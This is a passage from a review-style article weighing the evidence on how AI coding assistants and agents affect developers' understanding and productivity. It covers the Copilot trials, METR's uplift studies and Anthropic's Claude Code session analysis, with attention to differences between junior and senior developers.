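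Developers also have to read and understand an explanation to benefit from it. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions, about the same as those who had pasted in the task description. Six people are too few to show that explanations are useless, and those who asked may have been the most confused. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised trial, by contrast, students who asked for explanations gained the most. But developers can easily pass on an explanation without reading it. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a mentor on an open-source training programme who had asked contributors why they made a change and received an answer written by AI.

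The reply raises the harder question of how much people still need to understand. If agents can change a system safely, the team needs to know less, and its cognitive debt may shrink even if the team learns nothing. All four experiments took the agent or assistant away, or replaced it with a limited chatbot, before testing what people understood. They show how people would cope during an outage, but not whether people who understand a system make better changes to it with an agent than people who don't. That comparison would be more relevant to teams that always have an agent.

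### No one ever understood the whole system

Another reply is that long before AI, large teams managed without anyone understanding the whole system. Storey agrees, citing 1988 research that found no single developer understood all of a large system. She argues that a team's members need to understand enough between them to make changes safely, and to know whom to ask. One engineer may know the charging service and another the accounts, as long as both know who can answer a question about retries.

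This reply is a good answer to anyone who demands that developers read every line, but it does not address Storey's worry that some parts of a system may now have nobody who understands them. When people wrote all the code, at least one person had once thought through each part, though that person might since have forgotten it or left. Most long-lived systems contained code that no one on the team had written, and with agents this can also be true of code the team released last week.

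How well a team understands code that AI helped it write probably depends on how the team works. Oertel and colleagues' participants, who wrote prompts and fitted the answers into their code, kept most of the advantage that authors have over strangers in understanding a program. An engineer who merges an autonomous agent's pull request after a quick look at the test results may be much closer to a stranger, but none of these experiments tested that.

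### Understanding of architecture

Most of the evidence concerns small pieces of code. Oertel and colleagues used single methods, and Balepur and colleagues used a game in three files. Qiao and colleagues asked some broader questions, such as which files would need changing to add a new error message. Alakmeh and colleagues came closest to architecture by scoring sketches, with up to two points for the right components and up to two for the relationships between them. Oertel and colleagues also mention an experiment by Chou and colleagues, in which a graph of an agent-built project drew 16 developers' attention to the relationships between its components.

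Someone who can diagram a system may still not know why it was designed that way. A student could correctly sketch the charging service, the accounts service and the messages between them without knowing that the messages replaced a lock, or what would go wrong if someone put the lock back. Naur would say that this student had only part of the theory. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes examining people's understanding further by combining their prompts and screen recordings with explanations they give afterwards. Researchers score these explanations separately for understanding of the process and of the solution.

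None of these experiments measures cognitive debt as Storey defines it, because they test individuals, mostly students, on code that is a few hours old. A team's understanding could be better than its members' scores suggest if they know different things, or worse if they have all skipped the same difficult part. One sign Storey suggests is a developer making a change and getting an unexpected result, which teams could record during their ordinary work. Companies could count these surprises for a year or two to see whether they are more common in teams that leave more of the code to agents.

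## Productivity gains from code completion, by experience

The belief that AI helps junior developers most comes largely from trials of code completion that began in 2022. Agents have since overtaken code completion tools, and even for those tools, the evidence from the trials is weaker than later summaries suggest.

### An HTTP server in less than half the time

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 95 professional programmers, recruited through the freelancing website Upwork in May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the public. The researchers gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server in JavaScript that passed 12 automated tests. Such a server reads a request for a web page and returns either the page or an error code. Programmers who finished faster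 were paid more, from $20 for over two and a half hours to $160 for half an hour or less.

The programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. The widely quoted figure of "55.8% faster" comes from this comparison and refers to a 55.8% reduction in time (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%). The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who completed the task and the survey. More people dropped out of the group without Copilot, so if the dropouts were slow programmers, the true benefit may have been larger.

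The participants had six years of coding experience on average. Each additional year reduced the time that Copilot saved by about eight minutes, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). There was firmer evidence that Copilot saved more time for people who programmed more hours a day and for those aged 25 to 44. Peng and colleagues concluded that such tools might help people move into software from other careers. But they tested eight characteristics on only 70 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

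### Trials at three companies

The freelancers worked alone on one short task, whereas *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers using Copilot in their ordinary jobs. It analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer had run to help decide whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft offered it by email to a random half of its participants in September 2022, and the rest waited until April 2023. Accenture offered it to 61% of participants at its offices in Southeast Asia, trained them, and made the others wait five months. The manufacturer invited everyone within about six weeks, in random order.

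The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot, and only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, so simply comparing the groups would understate Copilot's effect on the people who used it. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by, in effect, dividing the difference in output by the difference in use, which also magnifies random error. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the invited developers completed 3.9% more pull requests. The estimates imply that an average of about 18% of them had started using Copilot during those weeks, so the effect on users was about 22% (3.9 ÷ 0.18).

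The main analysis also uses later weeks, and gives more weight to weeks in which the groups differed more in their use of Copilot:

| Company | Developers | Increase in pull requests | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

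The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the combined figure, the interval is 26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or 5.9% to 46.3%. Copilot may therefore have added anywhere from one pull request for every 17 that developers would have completed without it to nearly one for every two.

This uncertainty remains even with almost 5,000 developers because their output varied enormously. Developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, while one completed 892 in a single week. The combined figure also gives more weight to the more precise estimates, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of it and the manufacturer, which had most of the developers, for only 6%. When the paper appeared in the journal *Management Science*, Cui and colleagues added to the abstract that results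 vary across the experiments.

They also left out an earlier trial, which Accenture had abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The trial's records of who used Copilot are incomplete, but the best estimate is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including the trial would lower the combined increase to 21%.

### Juniors and seniors at Microsoft

Only Microsoft provided data on experience. Cui and colleagues divided its developers into two groups in three different ways:

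| Basis for the division | Increase in pull requests, lower group | Increase in pull requests, higher group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Pull requests before the trial | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

The lower group gained more in each case, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If Copilot helped both job levels equally, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The 95% interval for that gap, roughly calculated from the p-value, runs from seniors gaining 10 percentage points more to juniors gaining 76 points more. The three comparisons involve the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

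Job level is probably the best of these measures of seniority. Time at Microsoft, with a dividing line somewhere between two and four years, ignores experience elsewhere.

A simpler comparison, between everyone invited to use Copilot and everyone not yet invited, does show a significant difference between junior and senior staff. Invited juniors completed 13% more pull requests than juniors not yet invited, while invited seniors completed 8% fewer than seniors not yet invited. Cui and colleagues warn in their online appendix that this gap may partly reflect how many people in each group used Copilot. But low use cannot fully explain the result for seniors, because people who ignored the invitation should have produced as much as before. Copilot may have slowed some seniors down, or the invited seniors may have differed from the others in some other way.

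Later summaries often leave out this uncertainty. Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, an article for MIT's business school, reports gains of 27% to 39% for recent hires and junior staff and 8% to 13% for senior developers. Each range covers the separate estimates for pull requests, commits and builds (attempts to compile the code), with developers grouped by time at the company, and is not a margin of error. Demirer told Walsh that for more experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect".

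### Google and Tata 1mg

A trial at Google in the summer of 2024 did not find the same pattern. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) studied 96 of the company's engineers, who had all worked there for at least a year. Half could use AI features that completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and wrote or changed code on request. The engineers had to add a service that records messages from a made-up product, starting from ten files they had not seen before.

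The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without it. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time by 21%. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the average effect is about as uncertain as in the company trials.

Paradis and colleagues measured seniority by job level, from 3 for early-career engineers to 7 for those just below the executives. Engineers at higher levels were faster overall, by about 15% per level. They also seemed to gain slightly more from AI, the opposite of the pattern at Microsoft, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). Paradis and colleagues suggest that seniors may benefit more on complex tasks, because someone has to check and edit what the AI suggests. That is plausible, but the trial provides almost no evidence for it. The trial also included few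 real beginners and was small enough to miss a large difference in either direction.

At first sight, a study at Tata 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy, strongly supports the belief that juniors gain more. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) followed 300 engineers for a year as they began to use DeputyDev, the company's own AI system. DeputyDev reviewed pull requests throughout the year but wrote code only in the last six months. It could also edit files directly, so it falls somewhere between code completion and an agent. After adopting it, engineers in the lowest grade, SDE1, shipped 77% more lines of code, while those in the two higher grades, SDE2 and SDE3, shipped 45% more.

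But these figures seem to describe only the 30 heaviest users, since the totals nearly match. Nobody assigned these engineers to use the tool heavily, and they may have done so because they had a lot of code to write. Kumar and colleagues compare them with the 30 lightest users, whose output fell by 11%. They describe the two groups as matched on earlier productivity, but the light users had shipped 50% more code than the heavy users before the tool arrived. The SDE3 figure is especially weak because the heavy users in that grade had previously shipped only about 7,500 lines, roughly as much as one or two average members of the group.

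The tool's records also raise doubts about whether it caused the larger increase among juniors. SDE1 engineers shipped about 62,000 more lines than before but accepted only 46,000 lines from the tool, while SDE2 engineers accepted 92,000 but shipped only 35,000 more. If AI-written code explained the increases, the SDE2 engineers should have gained the most. They may have used AI mainly for code they would otherwise have typed themselves, and the juniors may also have been getting faster as they settled into their jobs. But SDE1 engineers who hardly used the tool shipped 8% less than before, so settling in probably doesn't explain the juniors' whole increase.

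### Why novices might gain more

There is good reason to expect novices to gain more from completion, because it supplies knowledge that experienced developers already have. In Peng and colleagues' task, for example, the server had to return the code 404 if a file was missing and state the exact length of any page it sent. Someone who has written a server before remembers these rules, but a beginner has to look them up, and may get them slightly wrong and then have to find the mistake. With completion, the beginner types the start of the line and the tool suggests the rest.

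Suppose a beginner needs 120 minutes for such a task and spends 60 of them looking things up and correcting small errors, while an expert needs 40 minutes and spends five of them that way. If code completion removes four-fifths of this work, the beginner saves 48 minutes, or 40% of the total, and the expert saves four minutes, or 10%.

Two studies support this explanation. In Shen and Tamkin's study, AI no longer clearly made people faster once everyone had syntax hints. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 developers at a technology company. Over 65% of respondents had relied on Google Search before they had an AI assistant, and some began using an assistant to learn an unfamiliar package or programming language.

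However, 42% of those surveyed had more than 20 years' experience, and senior developers also have to look things up when they use a new language. If this explanation is right, the benefit should depend on how well people know the language and library, and years of work should matter only because they usually bring such knowledge. Peng and colleagues did not find that programmers who preferred Java or Python gained clearly more on the JavaScript task, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a larger gain.

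Completion fills gaps in syntax and library knowledge, but it does not tell a beginner whether to split a payment system in two.

### Why the figures may mislead

In Cui and colleagues' data, a one-line correction and a month's work each count as one pull request. If Copilot led juniors to submit more small changes and seniors to attempt larger ones, juniors would appear to gain more even if both groups benefited equally. Seniors also do much of the design and review, which don't add to their pull request count, and extra code from juniors gives them more to review.

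Cui and colleagues could not examine the code itself, and their indirect measures of quality gave mixed results. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% at Microsoft, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17% at Accenture.

Differences in use also affect the comparison. By the end of the study period, 82% of Microsoft's newer staff and 72% of longer-serving staff had tried Copilot. The correction for people who ignored the offer accounts for this difference, but it counts anyone who had ever tried Copilot as a user, and longer-serving staff were more likely to stop using it. The estimate may therefore understate the gain for longer-serving staff who kept using it. The comparison by job level does not have this problem, because junior and senior staff were about equally likely to keep using Copilot.

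Juniors also tend to get smaller and more clearly specified tasks, which suit completion. At Microsoft, developers did their own work, so the juniors' larger gain may come mostly from the tasks they were given. The freelancer and Google trials avoid this problem because everyone in each trial did the same task, but their results point in opposite directions on whether less experienced developers gain more.

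Most of these studies come from organisations with an interest in the result. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs two of the researchers who analysed the company trials. Google and Tata 1mg assessed their own tools. The three company trials had no preregistered analysis plan, which leaves more room to choose favourable comparisons afterwards. But Cui and colleagues report the abandoned Accenture trial, which counts against Copilot.

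Juniors probably gained somewhat more than seniors from completion on routine coding, since the explanation is plausible and most estimates agree with it. But the evidence is too weak to establish how much more.

### A trend for juniors, no consensus for seniors

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023, 27 of which explicitly examined productivity. Only six of these discuss developers' experience in relation to the results, and the review cites five of the six to support the claim that juniors tend to benefit more. One of the five is Peng and colleagues' experiment, with its borderline result. Another is a trial by the research organisation METR that recruited only experienced developers, so it could not measure how much juniors gain.

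The six studies do not include the company trials or the Tata 1mg deployment, although the review cites both on how long code review takes. Adding them would strengthen the apparent trend for juniors, but they have the weaknesses already described.

For senior developers, the six studies reached different results. Two found smaller gains than for juniors, METR found no significant effect of experience, one found benefits only for experienced developers, and one found that experienced developers became less productive. Wittig and colleagues think the studies are hard to compare because they measure productivity differently. They counted 187 measures across the 45 studies, while a typical study used about five. One study may time a single task, another may count pull requests over several months, and a third may use developers' own sense of whether they are faster. The choice of measure affects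 the results, since 71% of those based on developers' impressions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

This problem is probably worse for seniors than for juniors, though the review does not test that. Juniors spend much of their time writing code, which nearly all of these studies measure in some way. Seniors also review other people's code, maintain old systems and make design decisions. A senior could therefore appear to gain from AI in a study that times a coding task, but appear to lose in one that counts their own contributions while they are spending their time on reviews.

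## Productivity trials of agents with experienced developers

The company trials of Copilot counted pull requests, but METR measured how long developers took to complete tasks. The developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, AI made experienced developers slower. The results of a second trial suggest that AI made developers faster, but the size of the gain is hard to measure because many developers by then didn't want to work without AI, even for a study.

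### Slower with AI in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers working on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers typically had more than ten years of experience and had worked on their project for five years on average.

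Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a two-hour task would take about two hours and 23 minutes. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the model log T = α + βA + δ log F, where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so an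 increase of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

The developers did not notice that they had slowed down. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that would have taken 100 minutes by hand, they spent 119 minutes and thought they had spent 80. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could judge reasonably well which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI would affect them. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

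Working with AI may be more comfortable. One developer said it "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. But another noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether the developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

Whatever its cause, this gap is a reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much faster they have become. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR itself says there are reasons to doubt gains of that size.

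### Familiar code

Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism made the slowdown worse by leading developers to keep using AI.

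These drawbacks matter less when AI supplies something the developer lacks. One participant had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit, and estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". Developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One explained that the model had no information about which line had to stay because of an odd case in older data. Naur would call this knowledge part of the theory of the program, and the developers had a lot of it after five years on a project.

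For the second half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand how much experience they had with each type of task. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. The ratings were self-reported, and the study had too few tasks to reliably test all 21 possible causes it examined.

Familiarity is still a better explanation of the slowdown than years of work. All 16 developers were experienced, so years of work could not account for much of the variation among them, but each developer's familiarity could vary widely from task to task. If this is right, a senior engineer new to the code might gain a lot from AI, while a junior who has spent two years on one payment service might gain little when changing it.

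It is also uncertain how far the 19% applies to other developers and projects. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies from trial to trial as much as effects do in medicine and economics. If so, similar trials could find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even if AI did not improve. This range depends heavily on the assumption, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalising from one trial of 16 people.

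### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. In the trial, 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience completed more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

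| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time. The change among returning developers is harder to dismiss, since a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance alone would produce one this large only about one time in 40. But six of the original developers did not return, and those who did had months to get better at using AI, so better tools may not explain the whole change.

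METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the trial tended to lose the tasks and people that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI shortens six to 90 minutes each and the other four to 40 minutes each. With AI, all ten take 700 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI helps least, the trial compares 540 minutes with 600 and finds a saving of 10%. The coin toss cannot correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for submitted tasks.

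Some developers declined to take part at all. Suppose a second developer also has ten 100-minute tasks, and AI shortens each to 40 minutes. This developer would lose the most time by working without AI, and so stays out of the study. Together, the two developers save 45% of their time (1,100 minutes instead of 2,000), but the trial still finds a saving of 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the refusals are a poor measure of how much AI had improved.

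Other tasks were lost after random assignment because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on tasks that turned out harder than expected, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would not correct this, since they had not foreseen the difficulty.

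Agents also made working time harder to record. A developer may start an agent on one task and spend the next half hour on another. If the developer logs that half hour under both tasks, it is counted as an hour of work, which would make AI look slower than it was.

The argument that the estimates are too low depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI helps most, but in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong on average. If they withheld tasks on which AI only seemed to save time, the bias is smaller than the example suggests.

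In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used the published data to examine how AI's effect on task time varied. AI reduced time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some ability to predict where AI would help more. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals. The difference may also reflect task length more than expectations, since only long tasks can be shortened by an hour.

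TFD estimates that the developer who benefited most saved 25%. To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the study. This gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not offer the figure as a best guess. This calculation shows that quite strong selection could turn a 6% saving into a substantial one, but it does not imply the several-fold gains that some developers report.

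Time saved is also an incomplete measure of the benefit. When AI cuts a task from 20 hours to two, it saves 18 hours only if the developer would otherwise have done the task. If the task was never worth 20 hours, the benefit is the value of the result minus the two hours spent on it. For this reason, METR has since distinguished gains on the tasks people did before, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in the value of their work.

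### Two models on one research task

Researchers can stop developers from withholding tasks by choosing the task for them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this method. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further on new data). Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

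People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4). Everyone in the trial had AI, so people who refuse to work without it had no reason to decline to take part.

But the pilot compares two models and has no group without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helps. If a person would need 12 hours to reach the same performance without AI, Opus 4.6 would save a third of the time and Fable 5 almost two-thirds. The 1.8-fold difference would be the same if the person needed only six hours, but Opus 4.6 would then slow them down by a third and Fable 5 would save about a quarter of the time.

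The task also suits agents unusually well. An agent can time the script after every change and see at once whether the change worked, but it has no such immediate test when deciding how to divide a payment system. The result is good evidence that newer models can make people considerably faster at this kind of work, but it provides little evidence about maintaining a large system with years of undocumented history.

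### Robotics engineers new to agents

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, a small industrial study from October 2026, Fares and Herbold (2026) also used fixed tasks and compared work with and without AI. They observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. The engineers had 7 to 14 years of experience with RobotStudio, the software they use to simulate the robots. On two days, eight weeks apart, they worked on six kinds of task that their team lead had taken from real projects, half with an agent and half without. One engineer missed the second day.

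The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The team lead also gave the agent-assisted solutions lower average marks for how well they worked, though he knew which solutions were agent-assisted. The agent came closest to being useful on a highly repetitive task, writing routines to move a robot between every pair of a set of positions. The agent-assisted solutions to this task were about as good as those written by hand, but on the second day one of the two engineers using the agent still ran out of time.

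Part of the problem was how the engineers used the agent. They asked it to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it often rewrote large parts of the code. As the conversations grew longer, it drifted away from correct solutions. The engineers also ignored almost all the instructions that the researchers had prepared for common jobs, and were not used to working in a text-only terminal. Practice would not have solved everything, because the agent could read the code but could not see the simulated robot move.

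Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two tasks with the agent, the one with the most robotics experience finished one, and the one who rarely or never used AI finished none. But on every task that both did by hand, the daily AI user was also at least as fast as the engineer who rarely or never used it, so this person may have been quicker regardless of AI experience. Four participants are too few to separate these explanations.

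It is also unclear whether practice helps. Between the two days, the engineers could use the agent in their normal work, and the researchers gave the agent the programming manual. Afterwards, its solutions broke fewer of the company's coding rules, but the engineers still finished only one of nine tasks with it. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience did work faster with AI, but a second developer later reported having had over 100 hours, and the apparent gain fell to roughly zero when that person was included.

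The robotics engineers' beliefs also resembled those of METR's developers. After the first day, the engineer who used AI daily agreed more strongly than before that the agent speeds up development, despite having finished one of three tasks with it and all three without it.

The study is weak evidence about current agents in general. Customers' code was confidential, so the company could not use a model over the internet. Instead, it ran Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, a model from 2025 that anyone can download, on a single graphics processor. The best agents of late 2026 are far more capable, but many firms face similar restrictions on where they can send their code. Fares and Herbold present their work as a case study and make no causal claims.

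### Seniors in late 2026, and the missing juniors

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and should not guide expectations of current agents. Experienced developers probably now work faster with AI, even in code they know well. METR judged, mainly from conversations with participants, that this was already likely in early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. The size of the speedup is much less certain, because METR's comparison with unaided work used the agents of late 2025 and the November pilot had no unaided group.

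None of these trials can show whether seniors gain more or less than juniors, because none included a comparable group of juniors. Comparing METR's results with the 56% time saving among Peng and colleagues' freelancers would not answer the question either. The freelancers wrote a small program from scratch, and the two groups differed in tools, tasks and knowledge of the code as well as in experience.

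A better trial would give juniors and seniors the same agent and have both groups work in familiar and unfamiliar code. Researchers could then tell whether a senior's smaller gain, if there is one, comes from experience or from knowing the system. However, they would have to find juniors willing to do half of their tasks without AI. Observational studies of agent users avoid that difficulty but lack random assignment.

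## Whether experts or novices gain more from agents

Code completion probably helped juniors somewhat more than seniors because it filled gaps in their knowledge of syntax and libraries. An agent fills those gaps for everyone, and the developer still has to describe what the code should do and check the result. Seniors may be better at both, so they could gain more from agents than juniors do.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect agents to help experts more than novices. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) models AI that can only advise people and AI that can also do the work itself. AI that only advises tends to benefit the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. But the result for autonomous AI assumes that it knows less than the best humans. If it could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people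 would be worse off, so any advantage that agents give senior engineers may not last.

### Accepting an agent's code

Suproteem Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago, compared the two kinds of tool using data from Cursor, which added an agent to its code editor in November 2024. The data cover 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. Sarkar also compared 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight that did not. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, weekly merges in the 24 organisations rose by 39% relative to the other eight. Developers did not undo significantly more of their changes in the following six months.

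The comparison group has only eight organisations, so one or two unusual firms could shift this estimate a lot. The estimate also covers whole organisations, so it cannot show whether juniors or seniors produced the extra merges.

Sarkar compared how often developers with different levels of experience accepted the agent's code. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) had a 6% higher acceptance rate. For example, if the less experienced accepted 50 of every 100 changes, the more experienced would accept 53. The difference remained after Sarkar allowed for role, sector and seniority. With Cursor's completion tool, less experienced developers had the higher acceptance rate. This is the most direct evidence of a reversal, because both tools are part of Cursor.

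Experienced developers may accept more of the agent's output because they give it better instructions. They were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and developers who planned first had higher acceptance rates overall.

But developers can accept code without gaining much from it, or without reading it. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, which is more than twice the difference associated with 6.6 years of experience. Designers are unlikely to be better than engineers at directing an agent or judging its code. They may ask for simpler changes or check them less carefully, and similar differences could explain some of the gap between juniors and seniors. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, was also cautious about the findings, writing that there is no "single definitive metric" for AI's economic impact on software engineering, according to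 LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025).

### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured whether people got what they wanted from an agent. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the transcripts and did not read them.

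Claude listed the decisions in each session and judged who made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Splitting a payment system in two would be a planning decision, so people still seem to make most such choices when they work interactively. But most of the decisions in that average were much smaller, and Anthropic left out automated sessions in which nobody talks to the agent.

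Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and noticing when the script gets an unusual case wrong.

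A session was a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91% to 92% for the others. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. Experts did only a little better than intermediates.

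Experts also got the agent to do more with each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, while a novice's led to about five.

Occupation mattered much less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, although Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to tell Claude they got what they asked for.

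Anthropic concludes that success depends more on understanding the problem than on being able to code. If this is right, it supports part of the case for architectural judgement, because people who know what a system has to do would remain valuable even when agents write it. But it also suggests that at least some of the necessary knowledge can come from outside programming.

### What the expertise ratings measure

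The ratings cannot show whether seniors do better than juniors, because a junior may know a particular task better than a senior does. The small gap between occupations is also hard to interpret because people choose their own tasks. An accountant who succeeds in automating a monthly report might still fail at the work that software engineers give to Claude Code. Anthropic's adjustments for subject and value reduce this problem, but two tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty even if hiring someone to do them would cost the same.

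A more serious problem is that Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. Suppose two people receive equally good code, but only one asks the agent to test it. That request can raise the person's expertise rating, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. If an agent misunderstands a clear request and the session goes badly, Claude may also underrate the user's expertise. The gap in partial success does not depend on tests, but it still depends on Claude's reading of the same transcript.

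Some of the gap is probably real. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This measure depends partly on a count of lines, which is harder to confuse with how competent someone sounds.

Even with a perfect measure of expertise, Anthropic's results could not show who gains more from the agent, because Anthropic did not observe anyone working without it. Experts would also have succeeded more often by hand. If novices would have succeeded in 1% of these sessions without the agent and experts in 25%, the agent added 14 percentage points for novices and at most 8 for experts. But the results are also compatible with both groups succeeding in 10% without the agent, in which case experts gained more.

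The sessions are also too short to test architectural judgement. Anthropic cannot tell whether people later used the code or threw it away. A bad decision about how to split the payment system could count as a verified success in the session where someone made it.

### Gains on GitHub before agents spread

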